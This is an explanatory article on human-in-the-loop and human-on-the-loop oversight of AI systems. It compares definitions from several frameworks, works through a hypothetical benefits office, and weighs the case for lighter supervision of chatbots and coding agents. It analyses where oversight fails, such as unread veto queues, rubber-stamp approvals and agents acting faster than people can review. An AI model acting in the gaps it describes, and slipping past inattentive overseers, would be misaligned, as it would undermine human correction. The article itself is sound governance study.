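# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI systems whose users judge the outputs themselves

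## AI systems that leave the judging to their users

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways for people to catch an automated system's mistakes. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person acts, usually by approving it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by default and a person can step in. Much of this vocabulary was developed for machines that act on the world directly, such as aircraft and weapons. Many AI systems now in use instead produce an answer, a draft or a proposed action for a user, who decides what to do with it. If on-the-loop supervision were enough for these systems, it would save a great deal of money and time. The argument that it is enough, because the user already judges every output, assumes that users can judge what they receive and actually do so.

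Four cases show the range of these systems. A tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give, reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. A clerk edits and sends a customer letter drafted by a language model (software that generates text from patterns in its training data). A radiologist reads an X-ray on which an image-analysis system has marked a possible tumour. A programmer works with a coding agent, a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps and runs other software. Before deleting a folder, the agent displays the command and waits for the programmer's approval.

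In each case the designers rely on the recipient to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and nobody else checks the output first. A spam filter, by contrast, discards messages without showing them to anyone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this a dual role, because the same person uses the system for their own ends and oversees it. The two roles can conflict, as when the programmer wants the task finished and careful oversight delays it. One remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is for organisations to keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when an output gets through, which is impossible for a tenant using a chatbot alone.

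The cases differ in how much there is to judge. The mark on the X-ray is a single claim that is either true or false, though it may take a biopsy to find out. A letter can be correct in every sentence and still omit an important deadline. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer to compare them with, and that agents also generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. The cases also differ in when a mistake takes effect. The chatbot's answer has no effect until the tenant acts on it, whereas the command runs as soon as the programmer approves it.

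### Who decides and who bears an error

Three other parties are involved besides the user. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and makes it available, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as the hospital where the radiologist works. An affected third party is anyone else who feels the consequences, such as the patient, the clerk's customer, or the people whose records were in the deleted folder. One party can hold several roles. For example, when the tenant uses a chatbot that a company developed and offers directly to the public, the company is both provider and deployer.

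The user makes the decision in all four cases, but the user is not always the one harmed by a mistake. The tenant who trusts a wrong answer suffers the consequences themselves. If the radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion, it harms the patient, who never saw the suggestion and could not question it. People who would be harmed by a mistake have more reason to look for it, but they often know the least about the subject, like the tenant, who asked because they did not know the law.

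Deployers and providers rarely judge individual outputs, but they influence every decision users make about them. The deployer sets the clerk's workload and can reward or punish the clerk for rejecting drafts. The provider affects how often the system is wrong and what the screen shows alongside the answer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and that the burden now falls almost entirely on users.

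Contracts between providers and individual users also place responsibility on the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual use of the chatbot Claude, make users responsible for all tasks that Claude carries out on their behalf. They also cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the preceding six months. A tenant on a free plan who loses a home over a wrong answer could therefore recover at most $100, although Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions do not allow all such limits. Microsoft's consumer terms for its assistant Copilot (2025) similarly make users "solely responsible" for the actions they request and for any responses they choose to publish. The patient and the clerk's customer are not parties to these agreements, so the terms alone do not settle what affected third parties can claim.

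### One benefits office in three versions

A hypothetical public office uses an AI system to produce 1,000 letters a month advising people who claim benefits, and 30 of them (3%) contain a serious error. One such letter wrongly tells a claimant that a part-time job will not affect her payments, and a year later she owes the office money. The office could run the system in three ways.

| Version | How advice reaches the claimant | Who judges it | Who bears a serious error |
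|---|---|---|---|
| A | An adviser must approve each letter before it goes out | The adviser | The claimant |
| B | Each letter goes out after an hour unless an adviser stops it | The adviser, if they look in time | The claimant |
| C | Claimants ask the system directly | The claimant | The same claimant |

In every version, the office is the deployer and the company that built the system is the provider. In versions A and B, the adviser is the user and the claimant is an affected third party. In version C, the claimant is the user, but a partner or child who lives on the same payments is still an affected third party. To keep the comparison fair, suppose version C also produces 1,000 answers a month, with serious errors in 3% of them.

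The system then makes 30 serious errors a month whichever version the office chooses. The versions differ in how many of these errors people stop, which depends on what those people do. An adviser in version A who approves everything without reading lets through all 30, as does an adviser in version B who never opens the queue. The adviser knows the benefit rules but may know little about the claimant's life, and so is more likely than the claimant to notice an error about the law. The claimant is more likely to notice an error about her circumstances, because she knows her own hours and rent better than anyone, though she may never have read the rules.

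Stopping letters also has a downside. The other 970 contain no serious error, and each one that an adviser holds back by mistake leaves someone waiting for advice they could have used.

### What providers tell users to do

The public chatbots work much like version C, and their providers ask users to do the checking. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, as it stood in late October 2026, has the advice "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source". OpenAI also asks users there to verify quotations, data, technical information and references, and to open the links when accuracy matters. Its tips for workplace customers include "Keep a human in the loop for important work".

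Anthropic gives its users two standards for checking Claude's answers. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, the company tells them not to treat Claude "as a singular source of truth" and to "carefully scrutinize any high-stakes advice". It also recommends reading the web pages that Claude cites, which may contain context that the answer lacks. Anthropic's contract is stricter and tells users not to rely on any outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy". Anyone who followed the contract exactly would redo much of the work they had hoped to save, and probably few people do.

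Google's advice on checking responses from its chatbot Gemini is narrower on its help page than in the chat window. The help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, asks users to double-check what Gemini produces about people, and not to rely on responses as "medical, legal, financial or other professional advice". The footnote in the chat window, as quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*, reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it."

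Microsoft's Copilot terms of October 2025 contain the oddest wording. Microsoft gives users the ordinary instruction to "check the information you get from Copilot" before they decide or act, but it also describes the product as "for entertainment purposes only", in a document that covers shopping and tasks that Copilot performs on the user's behalf. ITPro reported that Microsoft confirmed the phrase needed updating after it caused some bemusement online.

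None of these notices includes an error rate. A claimant in version C who reads "double-check it" learns that mistakes happen, but not that 30 answers in 1,000 contain a serious one or which kinds of question produce them, so she cannot tell where to focus her checking. Mitchell and colleagues complain that providers urge users to audit and double-check while the mechanisms for doing so are "virtually absent". This criticism is too harsh on chatbots that link to their sources, because a reader can open the link and compare. It fits coding agents better, because the programmer may have no practical way to find out why the agent chose a particular tool or changed its plan.

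Such notices indicate what a provider wants from its users, but they are poor evidence that users comply. Microsoft's design guidance *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's notice as a good example that could reduce over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong outputs that users should have rejected. The same guidance warns that measures against over-reliance "can backfire" and advises designers to test them on a system's actual users.

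### Where the loop comes from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions (aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning), each with a different job for the human.

In control engineering, a loop is a cycle of measuring and correcting. An autopilot measures the aircraft's heading, compares it with the intended one, moves the controls and measures again. Under supervisory control, the computer runs this cycle by itself, while a person sets the goals, watches the instruments and occasionally intervenes. The person is there to prevent harm when the automation goes wrong.

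With weapons, the person's job is to authorise their use. An early official use of "on the loop" appears in the United States Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which the service's secretary and chief of staff approved on 23 June 2009, according to the news release *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). One of the plan's assumptions describes supervisory control of unmanned aircraft, an older engineering idea, as "man on the loop". In a later passage on autonomy, the planners predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The loop is a military model of decision-making with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The planners expected that by 2047 technology could complete all four steps in microseconds or nanoseconds, and that people would still be able to override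 the system or change its level of autonomy instantly. They left political and military leaders to decide whether a machine may make lethal decisions at all. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* (2014) in February 2014, but the vocabulary had already spread. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a person must start an attack, can abort one, or has no part in it.

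The planners moved people from in the loop to on the loop since no pilot can approve a decision that takes a microsecond. That reason does not apply to most of the systems described here, because a chatbot's answer stays on the screen until the tenant has read it, and a letter can wait for an adviser. The office chose the hour in version B to save its advisers' time. Coding agents come closer to the Air Force's problem, as they can take many steps while the programmer is still reading the first.

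In machine learning, the human in the loop labels examples or rates outputs, and developers train the model on the results. This improves later versions of the system but may not fix the output the person is looking at. The thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer is an example. When a user presses it in Claude, Anthropic stores the related conversation and may train on it, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training.

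A programmer who approves an agent's command may be guarding against an accident, authorising an act and supplying training data all at once. The definition of "human in the loop" that Mitchell and colleagues use covers all three roles, because it includes anyone who gives feedback, validates outputs, makes decisions or labels data. By that definition, a claimant in version C who acts on wrong advice, loses money and then presses thumbs-down is a human in the loop, even though the click comes too late to prevent the loss.

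## The difference between approving and being able to stop

Versions A and B have the same adviser, letters and screen, but when the adviser is at lunch, the letters wait in version A and go out in version B. A definition that covers a thumbs-down click made after the money has gone is little use to an office choosing between them.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this difference. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively generate an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if two conditions hold. First, every default run of the process, meaning one in which nobody outside the process intervenes, effectively generates an output. Second, in at least one possible run, the person intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output, or changes the process itself.

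Baum and Laux use "decision" to mean any output, including a recommendation or a piece of text such as a benefits letter. "Effectively" means that the output takes effect, so a draft waiting in a queue does not count. Under both definitions, whether people are in or on the loop depends on what the process can or cannot do without them, not on their job titles. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

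### From level 5 to level 6

Engineers who study how people work with machines already had a finer scale. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a list of ten levels of automation, running from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action and leaves the person to carry it out. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it carries out its suggestion automatically unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts automatically and then tells the person.

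Version A is at level 5 and version B at level 6, a difference of one step out of nine on the scale. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents a change of kind as just another increase in machine authority. If the adviser doesn't respond, the letter is held at level 5 but sent at level 6. Suppose the adviser is ill for a day on which the system writes 50 letters. In version A, 50 people wait a day longer for advice, but nobody receives a wrong letter. In version B, all 50 letters go out on time, and at an error rate of 3%, one or two of them contain a serious mistake.

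The objection is sound, but the step from level 6 to level 7 can matter more to the people affected than the step from 5 to 6. An attentive adviser could stop the same bad letters at level 5 or level 6. At level 7, the letter goes out before anyone can stop it, and the adviser can only send a correction.

### During operation, after the fact and in advance

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement by when the person acts. In the synchronous form, someone watches the system at work and can step in before an output takes effect, like the adviser in version B. An adviser who stops a letter is necessary to that result, so a veto in version B can look just like a refusal in version A, but the two versions differ in how they treat the letters the adviser leaves alone.

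In the asynchronous form, someone reviews what the system has already done and corrects its future behaviour. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who did this for three months on a university statistics course, where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Long after the students had read the answers, the tutors read anonymised logs of the conversations, looked for undesirable behaviour and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to any changes based on it, and used it to update the assistant only once during the study. The tutors were on the loop, but their comments had few chances to change the assistant's behaviour, and they were never sure that their work made a difference.

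In the anticipatory form, people set limits before the system acts and do not watch it while it runs. The benefits office might bar its system from advising on debts, or a programmer might confine a coding agent to one folder. Every design choice limits what a system can do, so Baum and Laux add three conditions to distinguish this kind of involvement from ordinary design. The limits must apply to a live process, they must suit a specific deployment, and people must be able to revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may remain workable for agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to follow, but they have not yet fully developed the idea.

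The three forms offer very different protection. Only the synchronous form lets a person help the claimant whose letter is wrong today. Reviewing logs helps later claimants, and advance limits help only if whoever set them foresaw the problem. All three are "on the loop", so the claim that on-the-loop supervision is enough means little until its defender says which form they mean.

### Hard cases

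The adviser in version A approves every letter without reading it. Baum and Laux still place this adviser in the loop, because no letter takes effect without the adviser's click. That may seem too generous. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It cites Wagner's term for this, "quasi-automation".

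Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool's recommendation. EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were autonomous wherever operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The two views are compatible because Baum and Laux describe the officer's place in the process, while EDPS describes how much the officer contributes to it.

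A veto window can be too short to use. If the benefits office cut version B's one-hour window to a second, no adviser could react in time. Baum and Laux discuss a similar case, a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, and conclude that the driver is not meaningfully on the loop at that moment.

A window of thirty seconds is harder to classify because the adviser has time to press stop but not to read the letter. The adviser can still intervene, so on a literal reading they are on the loop, but they could only stop letters at random. Even the full hour can be too short when work piles up. If 40 letters enter the queue at nine o'clock and each takes five minutes to read, one adviser will have read 12 by ten o'clock. The other 28 will go out unread, even though the adviser could have stopped any one of them.

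An overseer may also do nothing because nothing is wrong. In version B, the adviser reads a letter, finds it correct and lets it go out. The letter would have gone out anyway, so the adviser made no difference to it. Baum and Laux still see value in the adviser's watchfulness, because the adviser would have stopped the letter if it had been defective. They regard such watchfulness as a large part of effective oversight.

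An adviser who has fallen asleep also leaves a record with no vetoes. On a day with 20 letters and an error rate of 3%, there is a 54% chance that no letter contains a serious error (0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times), provided that errors occur independently. A day without vetoes is therefore weak evidence of whether the adviser is paying attention, but a month without them is strong evidence that the adviser isn't, because about 30 of the 1,000 letters needed a veto.

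The last case is a batch that someone reviews before its release. Suppose the office collects a day's letters and an adviser goes through them in the evening. Baum and Laux classify decisions that go out only after such a review as synchronous on-the-loop involvement with a delay, because their criterion is whether the person can intervene before the output takes effect. That classification fits if the office sends the batch at eight o'clock whether or not anyone has looked at it. But if the batch stays put until the adviser releases it, the adviser is a gate under Baum and Laux's own first definition. Their phrase "released only after batch review" suggests this second arrangement, and if so, they have miscategorised the example. An office can tell which arrangement it has by checking whether the letters still go out when the adviser is absent.

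### In the loop of what?

Baum and Laux use a partly automated car to show that the same driver can stand in several positions at once, so whether the car has a human in the loop depends on which process one means. The car will not change lanes until the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It chooses a route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand is on the loop in advance.

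Hospitals have the same structure with more people in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a task such as reading a scan as an inner loop, and oversight as an outer loop around it. The radiologist has a role in both, and can override the AI's output and change the report for one patient. Other people act on the system as a whole. A clinical safety officer reviews patterns of error, a governance committee can limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. If the hospital says it keeps a human in the loop, it probably means the radiologist, who can change individual reports. The hospital can do this without requiring anyone to approve the system's continued use, which may go on by default until the clinical lead objects.

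For coding agents, the process can change from one step to the next. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) distinguishes four degrees of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026):

- The human directs and approves every step.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the human can pause it or take over at any time.
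- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for instance before it deletes a database.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

At the first degree, the human is in the loop for every action. At the fourth, the human is at most on the loop after the fact, and only if the audit can lead to changes. The two middle degrees combine both roles. A programmer whose agent edits files freely but asks before deleting a folder is in the loop for deletions and, as long as they can interrupt, on the loop for edits. Taken as one process, the agent's work fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions, because the programmer is not necessary for every output and the run does not always finish without them. Treating deletions and edits separately solves this, so an organisation that wants to describe its agents accurately has to do so action by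 action.

Version C of the benefits office contains two processes that are easy to confuse. The first produces the answer on the claimant's screen, and no adviser has to approve it. The claimant is necessary to this process because she has to type the question, much as Baum and Laux place a driver in the loop of navigation because the car cannot choose a destination by itself. But typing a question does not check the answer. The second process is her decision about the part-time job. She is in the loop of that decision too, since nothing happens to her payments until she acts, but this does not ensure that she judges the advice well, or at all.

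### Rival definitions

Other bodies use the same words for different arrangements. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, distinguish human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight. By the group's definitions, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considers impossible or undesirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

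The expert group would place the adviser in version B in the loop because they can intervene in every letter, but Baum and Laux would place them on the loop because the letters go out without their approval. Baum and Laux's scheme has no separate category for human-in-command. A manager who can restrict or withdraw a running system is on the loop, usually acting in advance or after the fact. If a manager decides never to introduce the system, neither term applies because there is no process to oversee.

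The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), is closer to Baum and Laux. With a human in the loop, a decision cannot go ahead without an affirmative act by a person, as when a doctor uses AI suggestions but makes the diagnosis. With a human over the loop, which PDPC treats as another name for on the loop, a person supervises and can take over when the system encounters unexpected events. With a human out of the loop, nobody can override the system.

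The examples are harder to classify than the definitions. PDPC's example of a human over the loop is a navigation system that offers a driver several routes. If the system waits for the driver to pick one, the driver is approving the route. If it later reroutes around congestion unless the driver objects, the driver can stop the change but doesn't have to approve it.

PDPC classifies online shops' product recommendations as out of the loop. Its short guide, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), describes recommendation engines as making the final decision without human involvement, yet it rates a wrong recommendation as no serious problem because the customer can still decide whether to accept it. These statements can both be true only if they concern different processes. The label applies to the shop's choice of which products to display, which no employee checks, while the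 reassurance comes from the customer's choice of whether to buy. Relying on the customer's judgment is reasonable for groceries. The label still fits when a claimant asks whether a job will affect her payments, but her ability to reject a wrong answer depends on what she knows about the rules.

Two companies in PDPC's framework illustrate its approach to supervision from a distance. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for people to review one by one. Grab calls this out of the loop, although it continuously reviews the model's performance. Suade Labs, which makes software for financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop to interpret results. It keeps a human over the loop to tune the model, because some of its users prefer missed cases to false alarms.

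| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | European Commission's expert group | PDPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser must approve each letter (version A) | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop |
| Each letter goes out unless an adviser stops it (version B) | On the loop, during operation | In the loop | Over the loop |
| Staff review a model's past results and correct it | On the loop, after the fact | On the loop | Out of the loop, going by Grab |
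| Staff adjust a model's settings to suit its users | On the loop, in advance | On the loop | Over the loop, going by Suade |

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) instead ties the terms to risk. It defines human-on-the-loop as supervising low-risk systems and calls human-in-the-loop essential where risk is medium or high. Human-in-command makes people the ultimate authority even over high-risk or autonomous systems. The paper's examples come mostly from clinical trials. A researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's safety predictions is in command, and one who confirms its choice of participants is in the loop. If nothing proceeds without their decision, Baum and Laux would call both researchers gates. The on-the-loop example is a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects and hands the difficult ones to a person. That person is also a gate for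 the difficult reports.

Matching supervision to risk is sensible advice, but it is a poor way to define the types of supervision. If on-the-loop supervision excluded high-risk uses by definition, a dangerous system that runs until someone stops it would have no proper name, and it would make no sense to ask whether on-the-loop supervision is enough for a high-risk use.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses another vocabulary, based on who leads the work. A system that advises a human decision-maker is "AI-in-the-loop", and "human-in-the-loop" applies where the AI drives the process and takes human input selectively. PDPC's doctor, whom both PDPC and Baum and Laux would place in the loop, becomes an example of AI-in-the-loop, as does the tenant with a question about notice periods. The relabelling has some practical value because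 the main risks differ. A human who leads may misunderstand the AI's output or rely on it too much, while an AI that leads may take a wrong action.

Baum and Laux's definitions are the most useful for comparing the three versions of the benefits office, because anyone can apply them by asking what happens if the person does nothing. They do not depend on how risky the system is or who seems to be leading.

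### What the labels leave out

The adviser in version A who approves everything without reading it stops no errors, while an adviser in version B might stop 20 of the 30. If the two advisers swapped places, the result would reverse. Baum and Laux state that their categories describe causal positions and do not guarantee that anyone in those positions is effective.

Their third definition concerns effectiveness. It describes a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They admit that there is no settled threshold for "substantially". They also hold that an overseer is always on the loop, although the same person may also act as a gate. EDPS does not separate these roles. It says oversight includes the active involvement of anyone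 who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it attaches most importance to review before an output takes effect.

People in the same position can also differ in how much their judgement depends on the system. Baum and Laux compare a judge who considers a computer's estimate of reoffending risk with a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The judge can assess the case independently, but the clinician may have worked with the system's alerts for so long that they have learned to judge danger by its standards. The clinician can still override the system, but may overlook the same patients it misses. An adviser who learned the benefit rules from the system's own letters would have this problem in either version A or version B.

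Whether people can stop a system depends partly on their formal position. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. A group that can only advise is not on the loop under Baum and Laux's definition, since it cannot intervene to alter the result. EDPS also describes operators who have the right to override a system but don't use it because they fear the consequences if the system's recommendation later proves correct. Similarly, an adviser who has a working stop button but whose manager complains about every delayed letter is on the loop, yet may still let bad letters go out.

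## What role the user plays, and the argument for lighter supervision

An organisation that promises a human in the loop may mean the user or a member of the deployer's staff. On the first reading, the user fills the role because an answer has no effect until they act on it. On the second, stricter reading, a staff member must approve each answer before the user sees it.

Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, follows the stricter reading. When an adviser asks a question, Caddy drafts an answer with references. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the draft goes first to an experienced supervisor. The adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. Caddy's developers mean the supervisor when they write "human in the loop", but the term could also describe the adviser, who decides what to tell the client,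 and the client, who decides what to do about it.

The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, relies on the user alone to check the AI's output. In two pilots, its advisers used an AI tool to draft more than 500 letters confirming the advice they had given clients. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports that over 45% of the letters were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. These figures measure what advisers accepted, so a letter with an unnoticed mistake would count as ready to send. But an adviser who took part in the conversation with the client is well placed to notice mistakes in the letter's account of it.

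The users of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for the public, are ordinary citizens, and officials look at their conversations afterwards. In one round of testing, officials scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026).

All three organisations could truthfully say they keep a human in the loop. The benefits office in version C could say the same, even though no employee reads an answer before the claimant does.

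### One person in two roles

A user who acts as the gate is often also the only person watching for problems. Baum and Laux call this role duality, and it resembles the dual role that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The user is part of the process but, as its overseer, should also judge it from outside. In version A, the adviser's job as the gate is to get correct letters out, but as the overseer the adviser must also notice recurring errors, such as mistakes about part-time jobs, and report them even if that delays every letter.

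Baum and Laux see no contradiction in giving both roles to one person, but they warn of conflicts. An adviser who has already approved 200 letters about part-time work has a reason not to discover that the rule in them was wrong. Daily use makes the adviser familiar with the system, which helps, but it can also make the system harder to doubt. Baum and Laux also warn of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence.

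They propose two remedies for cases where nobody else can take over the oversight. One is to add independent overseers at other levels, who review patterns across many decisions or check that the organisation follows the law. The other is to make disagreement visible by comparing the user's judgements with an independent benchmark. The benefits office could ask a specialist to decide 20 cases a month without seeing the system's letters, then show advisers where their approvals differed from the specialist's decisions.

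The independent overseers would be on the loop, so Baum and Laux reach a conclusion close to that of the argument for lighter supervision. However, they want on-the-loop supervision because the user's judgement may be compromised, whereas in the argument below it is enough because the user's judgement is good.

The claimant in version C has only one of the two roles. She decides whether to accept the output in her own case, but nobody has given her the preparation that Baum and Laux require of someone who oversees the system.

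### The argument in five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every output reaches the user before it takes effect.
2. The user can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. The user does check.
4. The user may refuse the output, and either bears the harm of an error or answers for those who do.
5. Errors that users miss become visible to a supervisor in time for someone to correct them.

Therefore, no second person need approve each output, and on-the-loop supervision by the deployer suffices.

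The conclusion leaves the user's own decision in place and concerns only whether an extra person, such as Caddy's supervisor, adds enough to justify the extra work. Suppose advisers in version A catch 20 of the 30 serious errors, and a second adviser would catch half of the other ten. The second adviser must read the 980 letters that got through, which at five minutes each takes about 82 hours a month, or 16 hours for every extra error caught. The office might prevent more harm by spending those hours finding out why the system makes the errors, though sparing someone a year of debt may also be worth 16 hours of work.

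When answers appear within seconds, as in version C, no employee can step in before the user reads one. On-the-loop supervision must then consist of limits set in advance and review afterward, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5.

Premises 2, 3 and 5 depend on how well people check and how soon organisations learn of mistakes, which the following sections cover. Premises 1 and 4 depend mainly on how a system is set up and who is affected by it, so the three versions of the benefits office are enough to test them.

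### Who accepts the argument and who rejects it

Anthropic comes closest to holding this view. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, by "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and advises policymakers against requiring such approval. The evidence comes largely from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The researchers take this as a sign of active monitoring.

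Interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), which is a form of oversight. But users also interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%). Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the agent. Its researchers acknowledge that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. They expect the shift away from approvals to be slower where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it.

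The UK Government (2025) accepts part of the argument in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, acknowledging that nobody can review each answer in real time when a chatbot must respond at once. For such chatbots, it asks departments to test the product fully before launch, check the live tool regularly and let users report problems for a person to review. It also requires humans to validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. Version C seems to fall under both rules, since it is a chatbot and a wrong answer can leave a claimant in debt. The office meets the second rule without doing anything if the claimant counts as the human who validates, but if an official has to do it, the office cannot let the chatbot answer such questions alone.

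American law makes premise 2 a condition for excluding some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 act created the exclusion, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions. The software must advise a health professional, and its purpose must include letting that professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. An equivalent of version C would not meet these conditions because it would advise patients directly.

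Other frameworks allow lighter supervision only where the risk is low. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate risk by how much a system influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Scheduling hospital appointments scores medium for influence and low for consequences, so they consider on-the-loop supervision enough. Predicting which students may drop out scores high for influence and medium for consequences, so they require a counsellor or teacher to review each prediction before anyone acts on it.

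Users who judge outputs well reduce the system's influence on the decision, which can lower the level of oversight required under Kandikatla and Radeljić's scheme. If the consequences are medium, reducing influence from high to low moves a system from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. If the consequences are high, the risk is still medium at the lowest level of influence, so someone must still approve each output. The scheme therefore supports the argument for lighter supervision for moderately serious mistakes, but not for the worst ones.

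*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining the arrangements, with a human in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. Many benefit claimants would qualify as vulnerable, which favours version A. For agents, IMDA recommends human approval at high-stakes or irreversible steps and regular audits of whether the human oversight works.

Practitioners often expect supervision to become lighter for a different reason. Almost all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as today's default, and many expected a move to human-on-the-loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, planned to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. This reasoning depends on errors becoming rare and doesn't require users to catch any. If the benefits office cut its error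 rate from 3% to 0.3%, there would still be three seriously wrong letters a month, and an adviser who had seen hundreds of good ones might not be looking for them.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument as applied to agents. They hold that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, and that prolonged use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, dispute premise 2 using the example of police work. They argue that to find an error in an AI-written analysis, an officer must already know the right analysis or work it out. The officer therefore either gains nothing from the AI or leaves its analysis unchecked.

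The dilemma does not always hold, because following a reference to a benefit rule is often quicker than finding the rule. Where it does hold, it applies to a second approver as much as to the user. Relins and Birks accept this and ask police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI instead of adding reviewers.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies federal safeguards to these systems even where an officer makes the final decision. The safeguards require more human involvement for systems with a higher expected impact, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

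### Does every output reach the user first?

Version A satisfies premise 1, since each letter waits for an adviser. Version B satisfies it only in a literal sense, because a letter can reach the adviser's screen and still go out unread. The argument needs the stronger premise that an output waits for the user's decision.

A defender of version B could reply that the office can limit the queue to the 12 letters an hour that a conscientious adviser has time to read. This would work, but it would remove most of the intended savings, because the adviser would read as much as in version A. The remaining advantage would be that letters still go out when the adviser is away, though nobody would check those letters.

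In version C, the claimant reads the chatbot's answer before she does anything, but wrong advice can harm her by leading her not to act. If the chatbot tells her that a part-time job will not affect her payments, she may start the job and never report it. Premise 1 still holds, because she read the answer first, but she has no approval button to press, and the office has no obvious moment to ask her to stop and check.

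Some outputs take effect because nobody looks at them. Relins and Birks describe a system that sorts incoming reports for the police and consistently gives low priority to one kind of crime. An officer who works down the list from the top may never open the reports at the bottom, so the system has in effect decided those cases. The best reply is that officers could also open a random sample from the bottom of the list. That would reveal the pattern, though often too late for the people whose reports had waited.

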